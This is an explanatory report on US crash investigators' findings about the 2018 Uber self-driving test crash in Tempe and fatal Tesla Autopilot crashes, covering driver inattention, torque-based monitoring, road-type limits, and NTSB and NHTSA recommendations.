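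Uber did not always enforce its safety rules. Its policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after crashes, but it never tested Vasquez, although her supervisor came to the scene immediately after the crash. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to drugs, but it cited the missing tests as evidence of a poor "safety culture", by which it means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation manages risk. The phone ban was in a general policy booklet, and Uber did not ask drivers to sign it separately.

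### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing safety drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to counter automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired and that Arizona's transportation department provided insufficient oversight.

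Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. She would have been able to see the car's headlights from more than 100 metres away, and Arizona law required her to give way. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres north, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to it. The board said only that drug use was "possibly" the reason she crossed. It could not tell whether she misjudged the car's approach or expected it to brake for her. The median also had an X-shaped area of brick that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash, but the board did not list the brick area among the causes.

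Arizona imposed fewer requirements on companies that kept a person in the car. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing empty cars had to state in writing that the cars could bring themselves to a safe condition after a failure. A company with someone inside only had to follow the laws for ordinary vehicles. Uber always had someone inside, so it submitted nothing. Like Uber, the state relied on the safety driver to keep the public safe, but it did not ask how the company made sure she was paying attention. California already required companies to obtain a permit, train their safety drivers and test in controlled conditions before using public roads.

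The NTSB ranked the causes of the crash in its statement of probable cause and put Vasquez's conduct first. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the board considered it a minor factor. They said it "barely cracked" the board's top ten concerns, because it appeared ninth and tenth in a list of 19 findings. But the findings are not listed in order of importance. The list begins with things that played no part in the crash, such as the car's mechanical condition, followed by praise for the emergency services.

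Green objects more persuasively that this ranking contradicts the board's own analysis. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If so, Uber should have expected its safety drivers to lose attention, and it seems strange to treat one driver's lapse as the main cause and the company's dependence on her as secondary. I would not call this a contradiction, since a predictable failure can still cause a crash, and the research does not show that people are unable to put their phones away. But the order of the causes is a poor guide to preventing the next crash, and the board did not follow it in its recommendations, all of which it addressed to institutions.

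### Deliberate distraction or complacency?

The NTSB called Vasquez's 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate engagement in distraction. After reviewing research on automation, it also described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The two descriptions are compatible, but the board did little to show that complacency caused her distraction.

The board's definition of complacency already includes looking at a phone instead of the road, so calling the driver complacent describes her behaviour without explaining it. Complacency could explain her behaviour only if it meant something that preceded it, such as a growing belief that the car did not need watching.

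Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, suggested something like this in a statement published with the report. He asked why anyone would look at a phone so often, and answered that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times successfully. That is plausible, but the NTSB's figures for her glances come from a single trip. Investigators could have tested the idea by checking whether she looked away more in video from March than in video from her first weeks alone, but they reported no such comparison.

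The trip provides little evidence that the safety driver's attention declined gradually. Her longest glance away from the road came on the first lap. She had put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, so boredom during that drive cannot explain why it was there. Drivers also look at their phones in cars with no automation.

The software had not worked perfectly that evening either. It had disengaged about 19 minutes before the crash, and the safety driver had switched it back on within about ten seconds of taking over. Incidents like this may even have encouraged her to look away, if they led her to expect an alert whenever she needed to take over.

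There are still good reasons to think that automation played a part. In an ordinary car at 45 mph, a driver who looked down for 26.5 seconds would probably leave her lane. Uber's software kept the car in its lane, so she could look away repeatedly without drifting. The 18 phone violations by other safety drivers also suggest that the problem was not unique to her. The evidence supports the claim that automation removed the usual consequence of looking away, but it does not establish that months of reliable driving had made her less vigilant.

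The distinction matters more for judging Vasquez than for judging Uber. People tend to blame someone less for a wandering mind than for choosing to watch television at work. Uber had to guard against both, and regular checks of the video could have caught either.

Landsberg also applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers, who he said removed the second employee because testing was going well. He refused to call the crash an accident because the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He did not excuse Vasquez, who knew that Uber prohibited phone use, or Herzberg, who he said shared responsibility for her own safety. He criticised NHTSA for leaving the states without clear leadership on testing.

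### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB made six recommendations after the crash.

| Number | Addressed to | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require companies testing automated driving systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including whether companies adequately monitor their safety drivers |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive safety drivers |
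| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish setting up a formal system for managing safety |

NHTSA already invited companies to publish self-assessments, but it did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied that it did not think mandatory self-assessments were appropriate at that time. It argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate the information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement.

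The lack of agreed measures is a reasonable objection to grading how well a car's software recognises pedestrians, but a much weaker reason not to ask whether anyone reviews the video of safety drivers. Even so, mandatory reports might not have exposed Uber's problems, because Uber could have reported that it had cameras, a phone ban and a drug-testing policy. A regulator would have needed evidence that managers were using the cameras and enforcing the rules.

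The day after the NTSB adopted its report, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told a Senate committee about a gap between federal and state responsibilities. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019) explained that NHTSA traditionally oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers. This division is hard to apply to a test car because it may not be clear whether the computer or the person is in control.

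Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and in October 2018 he ordered the creation of an institute to research automated vehicles and help develop policy. But the state had not changed its testing requirements by November 2019, when the NTSB noted that other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania responded more directly, with guidance in July 2018 that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two employees or one with enhanced training. Officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced this guidance. It did not require companies to apply for a permit, but all six testing in the state applied for one.

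Uber put a second employee back in its cars when it resumed testing in December 2018. The person in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, while the one in the passenger seat handled the tablet and served as a second observer. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Its earlier rules had allowed ten hours of driving, with a break after four and a half. Safety drivers also had to sign the phone policy separately, and any employee could ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern.

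The company also created a safety department independent of the teams developing and testing the cars, and hired experienced safety managers to run it. It expected to need until 2024 to put its full safety management system in place. The NTSB judged that these changes had only begun to address the problems it had found, and in recommendation H-19-52 it asked Uber to finish implementing the system.

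Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. If the car in Tempe had had this system and the chime had sounded after three seconds, Vasquez would have heard it about three seconds before the impact, with a little under two seconds left to look up, notice Herzberg and brake. That might not have been enough time, but the chime would also have sounded during her earlier long glances. One of these, on the first lap, lasted 26.5 seconds, and her supervisor would have had a report of it more than 20 minutes before the crash.

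## What did crash investigators find in the fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes?

The NTSB found that the drivers in three fatal Tesla crashes had stopped supervising Autopilot, and that the system's design had allowed this. It reached much the same conclusion about a fourth crash, in which nobody was hurt. In all four, the car drove into something large and the driver did nothing to prevent it. Two of the deaths happened on highways with cross traffic, although Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without it.

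Investigators of the Tesla crashes had to judge the drivers' attention largely from the cars' records of force on the steering wheel. Those records are much weaker evidence than the video from Tempe, which showed where the safety driver was looking.

### Williston: a truck across the road

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in a 2015 Tesla Model S. He had set the cruise control to 74 mph, 9 mph above the speed limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him.

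The car's data contained no sign that its systems had detected the truck, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Autopilot did not slow the car. The forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated. Tesla had designed both to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not a truck crossing the car's path. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none reported designing emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. NHTSA closed its own investigation of the Tesla systems in January 2017 without finding a defect.

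The driver had a much better chance of noticing the truck. The road was straight, the weather was clear and the sun was behind him. The NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The truck was in his lane for only part of that time, but he did not respond even then. His last action was to raise the cruise speed, almost two minutes before the crash.

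Investigators never learned what he was doing instead. They found no evidence that he was using his phone or either of his laptops, but damage to the phone and one laptop made that result inconclusive. He had not been drinking or taking drugs, and they found no sign of fatigue.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. It detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of those 37 minutes.

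The board concluded that the probable causes were the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The truck driver's blood contained the active ingredient of marijuana, but the board could not determine whether it had impaired him.

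The finding of overreliance is less certain than the finding of inattention. The board wrote elsewhere in the same report that investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive. Overreliance is a reasonable inference because his long hands-off periods show that he trusted Autosteer and disregarded the manual. But they do not show that he missed the truck because he trusted the car.

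### What a steering wheel can measure

Autopilot checked whether the driver was paying attention by measuring torque, the turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel. The weight of resting hands was enough to register, so the driver did not have to steer.

In the Williston car, the software started a timer when it detected no torque on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph, the instrument panel displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" after one to five minutes, with a longer wait when the car was following another vehicle. If the driver still applied no torque, the car sounded a chime, then a louder chime, and then displayed a final message. If he ignored that too, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Touching the wheel at any stage cancelled the warnings and restarted the timer, and a driver could repeat this indefinitely.

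Tesla shortened some of these intervals in September 2016. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a brief on a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, lists the new timings. The old and new intervals were both far longer than those allowed by a United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems that was due to take effect in early 2018.

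| | Williston car | Culver City car | UN regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First warning above 45 mph | After 1 to 5 minutes | After 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle | After 15 seconds |
| First warning at low speed | None at 45 mph or below, except on some curves | After 10 minutes at 8 to 25 mph | After 15 seconds |
| If the driver does not respond | Stops after two chimes and a final message | Starts slowing to a stop 30 seconds after the first warning | Deactivates after 1 minute without hands |

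The Williston driver received seven visual warnings. Six led to a first chime, but none led to a second. The car also detected his hands on the wheel seven times, which suggests that he usually touched it because the car had prompted him. The car monitored him only through wheel contact. He responded to every warning, and 25 seconds of contact was enough to keep Autopilot running for 37 minutes.

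Even constant contact with the wheel would not have shown that he was watching the road. The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is a visual task. A torque check can also wrongly flag an attentive driver who watches the traffic with both hands in her lap. A shorter interval makes drivers touch the wheel more often, but it does not show where they are looking.

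The sensor may also miss a hand that is on the wheel. The Culver City driver told investigators that he usually touched the bottom of the wheel lightly when using Autopilot, and that on the day of the crash he had kept a hand on the wheel while resting it on his knee. His car detected his hands for only 78 seconds in 29 minutes. He had an obvious reason to overstate his care, but a light touch could also explain part of the difference between his account and the car's data.

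This weakness affects the board's evidence as well as Tesla's design. In Senate testimony in November 2019, Sumwalt, the board's chairman, cited the low torque readings from Williston as a sign that the driver was highly disengaged, then called the same measure misleading. The best evidence of inattention in the Williston crash is that the driver did not respond to a large truck in daylight.

Tesla also introduced a "three strikes and you're out" rule in September 2016. After three warnings, Autosteer switched off and stayed off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The Williston driver would probably have lost the use of Autosteer well before he reached the truck. But the Culver City driver received four visual warnings in the 14 minutes before his crash and kept Autopilot on throughout. Only one of those warnings led to a chime, so visual warnings alone apparently did not count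 as strikes.

### Culver City: a fire truck behind another vehicle

The Culver City driver was commuting to Los Angeles in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 on 22 January 2018. A fire truck was standing diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing while its crew attended an earlier collision. The Tesla was following another vehicle at about 21 mph. When that vehicle moved right to go around the truck, the Tesla had no vehicle to follow and accelerated towards the 80 mph its driver had set. It hit the truck at 31 mph. The truck was empty, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

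The car detected a stationary object and sounded a collision warning only 0.49 seconds before impact. Its emergency braking never activated. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera and the radar both had to identify a threat before the car would brake, and that an unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent this. The manoeuvre that revealed the fire truck, called a "cut-out", is difficult for many manufacturers' systems because the obstacle comes into view so late.

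Avoiding the fire truck would have been much easier for a person. The vehicle in front changed lanes three to four seconds before the crash, and the recorded speeds imply that the Tesla was then at least 35 metres from the fire truck. Even if the driver had let the car accelerate for two seconds and then braked hard, at about 0.9 g, he would have stopped before reaching it. He might also have seen the flashing lights earlier, although the large vehicle ahead could have blocked his view.

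The driver told investigators that he never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness in the next lane thought the driver was looking down at a phone or another device in his left hand. His phone records rule out calls and texts but not other uses.

Before the Culver City crash, the car had gone 3 minutes and 41 seconds without detecting the driver's hands on the wheel. It gave no warning because it had slowed to below 25 mph, and at that speed the software allowed ten minutes before warning the driver. By August 2019, Tesla had reduced that limit to two minutes. A two-minute limit would have triggered a warning more than a minute and a half before the crash, but the driver could have cancelled it by touching the wheel and then resumed eating breakfast.

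The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of the system against Tesla's instructions, and a design that let him disengage from driving. It made the design part of the probable cause, whereas in the Williston crash it had listed the design only as a contributing factor.

### Mountain View: Autosteer leaves the lane

On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The car entered the gore, the paved triangle between the main road and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Its driver, 38-year-old Walter Huang, died in hospital.

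In the other crashes, Autopilot failed to respond to a vehicle blocking the road. In this crash, the lane ahead was usable, and Autosteer created the danger by leaving it. The car's collision avoidance systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator", according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. An attenuator is a cushion that absorbs the force of a car hitting a barrier.

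Early in the trip, Huang received two visual alerts to hold the wheel, and afterwards he kept his hands on it for longer stretches, according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech*. His hands were off the wheel for most of the last two minutes, and the car did not detect them at all in the final six seconds. The board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. The early alerts may therefore have led him to hold the wheel for longer without keeping his eyes on the road.

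The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists Autopilot's steering first in the probable cause, then Huang's failure to respond, which the board attributed to distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. The board also found that Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive.

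Two state agencies shared responsibility with Huang and Tesla. An earlier crash had wrecked the attenuator, the California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transportation department was slow to make such repairs. The board found that Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working.

Both California crashes happened on the kind of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot, so restricting the system to such roads would not have prevented either crash.

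### Delray Beach: the Williston crash again

The choice of road mattered much more in Florida. Less than three years after the Williston crash, a second Tesla drove under a truck's trailer in Delray Beach. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the circumstances.

| | Williston | Delray Beach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date and time | 7 May 2016, 4:36 p.m. | 1 March 2019, 6:17 a.m. |
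| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Road | US 27A, with a median and junctions | US 441, with a median and side entrances |
| Truck | Turned left across the car's lanes without giving way | Slowed at a stop sign but crossed without stopping or giving way |
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Driver's response | No braking or steering | No braking or other evasive action |
| Result | Roof sheared off, driver killed | Roof sheared off, driver killed |
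| Distance travelled after impact | 277 metres | 512 metres |

Both roads were outside Autopilot's operational design domain. Tesla's manual specified controlled-access highways, where trucks don't turn across traffic, but the software let drivers turn on Autopilot wherever it could detect adequate lane markings.

The Williston car had the information it needed to apply a restriction, because it used satellite positioning, map data and its camera's readings of speed signs to identify the type of road it was on. Earlier in the trip, on an undivided two-lane road, the software had capped its speed at 5 mph above the limit. Tesla classified US 27A as a "preferred" road because it had a central divider, so the software allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there.

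Tesla's software and its manual therefore used different definitions of a suitable road. A central divider separates a car from oncoming traffic, but it does not stop trucks from crossing at junctions. Even if Tesla had limited Autopilot to its "preferred" roads, the Williston driver could still have used it where he died. The software would have had to follow the manual's stricter definition to rule out crossing trucks.

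Drivers could easily misunderstand the manual too. In a statement attached to the Williston report, board member Christopher Hart pointed out that one of the manual's warnings recommended Autosteer only for "highways and limited access roads", and that US 27A is arguably a highway. He added that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or test how far the car can go. He also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to believe they did not need to pay attention. Sumwalt joined the statement.

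The Culver City driver's case supports only part of Hart's argument. He had never read his manual and had learned to use Autopilot from a salesman, but he told investigators that its name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. If he understood that before the crash, it did not keep him attentive.

The board cited the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot as the probable cause of the Delray Beach crash, much as it had for the Williston crash. But it was more pointed about the contributing factors. In the Williston report, it had criticised a design that let the driver use Autopilot against Tesla's guidance. This time it cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits.

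### Two recommendations to carmakers

The board had asked for both of these things in September 2017, eighteen months before the Delray Beach crash, in two recommendations to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, all of which sold cars with Level 2 systems. In H-17-41, it asked them to build in safeguards that limit a system to the conditions it was designed for. In H-17-42, it asked them to find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert a driver who is not. The first recommendation was directly relevant to the two Florida crashes, and the second to all four crashes.

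In a companion recommendation, H-17-38, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a method to verify the safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would use its powers if it identified a pattern of safety defects. Sumwalt told the Senate that this reactive approach was "misguided".

Five of the six carmakers replied to both recommendations. They described how they discouraged use in unsuitable conditions, how they monitored drivers, and how they might improve that monitoring. In August 2019, the board classified their responses to H-17-42 as acceptable but kept the recommendation open. This rating did not mean that a company had solved the problem. When the board made its recommendations, several of these companies were also using steering torque to check whether the driver was engaged.

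In February 2020, Claims Journal reported that Tesla had sent no formal correspondence about H-17-42 to the NTSB officials who track recommendations, more than two years after the board issued it. An NTSB spokesman said that most recipients answer within the prescribed 90 days.

Tesla did give investigators an answer to H-17-41 during their work on the Mountain View crash. According to Sumwalt, the company argued that limits based on a design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

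This fits Tesla's wider position that it tells drivers to stay attentive and that they remain responsible for the car. In its manual, Tesla told owners never to depend on the cruise control to slow the car adequately. It also warned that the car might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way, especially above 50 mph, a situation much like the one in Culver City. Tesla told Fortune (2019) that Autopilot "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and that drivers who ignore the warnings cannot continue to use it.

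Tesla is right that the driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road and choose when to use the system. But the company had already set limits that drivers could not override. Autopilot would not start unless the driver was wearing a seat belt, and its maximum speed depended on the road. Tesla's manual also defined which roads were suitable. It is therefore hard to see why a limit on the type of road should not apply in principle.

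The NTSB replied that instructions are not enough when a manufacturer can predict that drivers will disregard them. Safety specialists call this foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that a manufacturer could have expected and designed for. Sumwalt said that Level 2 cars could already identify the type of road they were on, and that the risk of misuse would remain until the systems worked only on suitable roads. He also argued that a Level 2 system needs an attentive driver to work as designed, so its manufacturer should check effectively that the driver is paying attention. Tesla's warnings were not an effective check in Williston, where the driver obeyed all of them but still did not see the truck.

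When the board completed its Mountain View investigation in February 2020, it issued nine more recommendations, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020). It addressed them to NHTSA, SAE International, phone manufacturers and the federal workplace safety agency, but not to Tesla. One asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring that account for foreseeable misuse, and another asked NHTSA to require systems that meet those standards. The NTSB (2026) replaced both with a new recommendation after investigating two fatal crashes involving Ford's system.

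The NTSB's two original recommendations to carmakers, H-17-41 and H-17-42, appear to be still open. The board's online summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, shows no closing date for H-17-42. A note beside H-17-41 and H-17-43, a related request to two industry associations, reads "this recommendation" was closed on 15 September 2024. The note is singular and comes after H-17-43, which suggests that only the request to the associations was closed. The board's request that NHTSA evaluate Autopilot for defects was also still open in March 2026, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), although NHTSA had by then reviewed hundreds of Autopilot crashes.

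## What did the federal regulator find in its review of 956 Autopilot crashes?

NHTSA concluded in April 2024 that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers' attention on the road. Its main evidence was 211 crashes, 13 of them fatal, in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Most of the drivers whose responses NHTSA could check braked in the last second or not at all, although they had satisfied Tesla's test of whether they were engaged. NHTSA had examined an earlier version of that test in 2017 and found no defect.

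### The first inquiry

NHTSA opened its first inquiry, PE16-007, seven weeks after the Williston crash. It covered about 44,000 cars. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the agency closed the case in January 2017.

Tesla's emergency braking system performed about as well as other manufacturers'. In NHTSA's track tests, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 both avoided most of the staged rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

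Judging how Tesla had dealt with inattentive drivers was harder. NHTSA cited a 1975 appeals court decision against General Motors and accepted that a risk created by owners' misuse can be a safety defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. It therefore ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and had tested safeguards. NHTSA decided that these measures appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk.

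The crash data seemed to support that decision. Most of the crashes developed in less than three or four seconds. In a General Motors study of drivers using similar systems, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds, like the Williston driver's, "uncommon, but foreseeable".

The weakness in this reasoning is that NHTSA was mostly judging Tesla's design process. Engineers can foresee that drivers will stop watching, yet add a warning that doesn't work. Tesla had introduced its "three strikes" rule only four months before the case closed, so there was little evidence yet of its effect. NHTSA left room to return to the subject, writing that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

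NHTSA did not open another Autopilot defect case for four and a half years. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked it for a new evaluation. NHTSA replied in June 2020 that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) pointed out that there were no minimum standards for the timing or type of alerts that keep a driver engaged. NHTSA therefore had no standard that Autopilot could fail, and would have to show that the design created an unreasonable risk.

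### Stopped emergency vehicles

The case that led to the recall began on 13 August 2021, when NHTSA opened PE21-020. The agency listed eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla had driven into a scene where first responders were already at work. The crashes, which included the one in Culver City, injured 17 people and killed one. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), most of them happened after dark, at scenes with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In every crash, Autopilot or Tesla's cruise control was on during the approach.

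In its request for data, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla to include any crash in which the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Autopilot can stop controlling the car just before a crash, and in the emergency-scene crashes it did so, on average, less than a second before impact. If NHTSA had counted only crashes in which Autopilot was still steering at impact, it could have missed many of the crashes it was looking for.

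By June 2022, the agency had removed one crash from its list and added six, for a total of sixteen. Where there was video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though all eleven cars had detected hands on the wheel. Only two of these drivers had received an alert about their engagement in the last five minutes, and four had received none since they last switched Autopilot on.

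All sixteen crashes took place on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla specified for Autopilot. As far as the cars could detect, the drivers were also using the system correctly.

NHTSA also examined 191 crashes of more varied kinds. It set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver had not responded adequately to what was happening on the road. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be conditions that Tesla warned about in its manual, such as ice, heavy rain or a road with cross traffic.

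Detailed logs existed for 43 of these crashes, and in 37 of them the driver's hands were on the wheel in the final second. This is limited evidence that drivers had been complying with Tesla's checks, because a driver who looks up in alarm will grab the wheel. The lack of alerts in the minutes before the emergency-scene crashes is better evidence of compliance.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, on 8 June 2022. It wrote that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, thought NHTSA had all but declared a defect (Krisher, 2022, *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*).

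### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It examined 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, in detail. It used video from the cars' cameras, data logs, and event data recorders, which store a car's speed, braking and steering around the time of a crash.

The other 510 crashes came from the following year. NHTSA collected them under a June 2021 standing order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving automated systems. For this supplemental set, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video or logs for only some of the crashes. Where it had neither, it rated its confidence in each assessment according to the data Tesla said it had. NHTSA reported that the two sets led to similar conclusions, but the detailed set is much stronger evidence.

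| Type of crash | Detailed set | Supplemental set | Total | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on the road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally overrode Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
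| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The frontal crashes, losses of traction and accidental overrides total 467. NHTSA excluded each of the other 489 because, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation.

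The table contains 29 fatal crashes, but NHTSA did not blame Autopilot for all of them. In eleven, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated. One involved Full Self-Driving, and four had too little information to judge. The remaining 13 were all frontal crashes, and 14 people died in them. NHTSA wrote that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot played an apparent role in "at least" 13 fatal crashes. The "at least" makes sense because some of the four unresolved cases might belong in the same group.

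NHTSA reported 49 injuries for the 211 frontal crashes, but it counted injuries only in the 143 that belonged to the detailed set. The total therefore leaves out a crash in North Carolina in March 2023, which fell in the period of the supplemental set. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA used the crash as an example of a hazard that an attentive driver would have seen.

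### Losing grip and losing Autosteer

In 145 crashes, the car lost traction on a wet or slippery road while Autosteer was on, and it generally left its lane almost immediately. NHTSA counted these crashes against Autopilot because Tesla recommended against using it in such conditions but did not stop drivers from using it. These crashes are weaker evidence of inattention than the frontal crashes. The driver's mistake may have been using Autosteer on a slippery road, since even an attentive driver can skid and may be able to do little once the car is sliding.

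In the 111 crashes involving accidental overrides, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept up its speed with nobody steering, and the driver might not notice until it drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases in the detailed set, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

Engineers call this mode confusion, meaning that a person misunderstands what an automated system is doing at that moment. In 2017, NHTSA looked at a few such crashes and judged them isolated events with different causes. After examining many more, it treated them as a pattern and attributed them mainly to disengaged drivers combined with Tesla's design of the system.

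### Time to see and time to brake

NHTSA's best evidence about attention comes from the frontal crashes in the detailed set. For 109 of the 143, investigators could work out how long before impact an engaged driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. In more than half of these crashes, an engaged driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

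Five seconds is usually enough time for an attentive driver to avoid a crash. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second and needs roughly 62 metres to stop if it brakes at 0.8 g. A driver who sees a stationary truck five seconds ahead is about 156 metres away, so she has three seconds to react before she must brake. With two seconds' notice, she would have to brake instantly. Attentive drivers could probably have avoided most of the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, but only some of the 42 in the next group. For the crashes that unfolded fastest, NHTSA argued only that prompt action could have made the impact less severe.

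In its closing summary, the agency said an attentive driver would have had adequate time to avoid or mitigate each of the 211 frontal crashes. The published measurements do not cover 102 of these crashes, so they support the conclusion less directly for those.

The measurements also start when the hazard becomes visible, before a supervisor can tell that the car isn't going to brake. That delay could explain some late reactions in the faster crashes, but hardly any in crashes where a truck or a parked car had been in plain view for ten seconds.

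Investigators could determine how the driver responded in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent. NHTSA did not publish how many drivers had plenty of time and still braked late. But if the 135 crashes and the 109 with measured visibility all come from the 143 detailed frontal crashes, as they appear to, at least 27 drivers had five seconds or more to react and did not brake until the last second, if at all. The true number is probably much higher.

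These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged. Tesla could have argued that its system had worked if they had instead ignored a series of alarms. NHTSA found the same pattern of late or missing responses across all versions of Tesla's hardware, so replacing older sensors or computers with Tesla's newer ones would not have been enough to fix the problem.

One of the fatal crashes closely resembled those in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. More than seven years after the Williston crash, Tesla's software still let drivers use Autopilot on a road with cross traffic.

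### Other carmakers' systems

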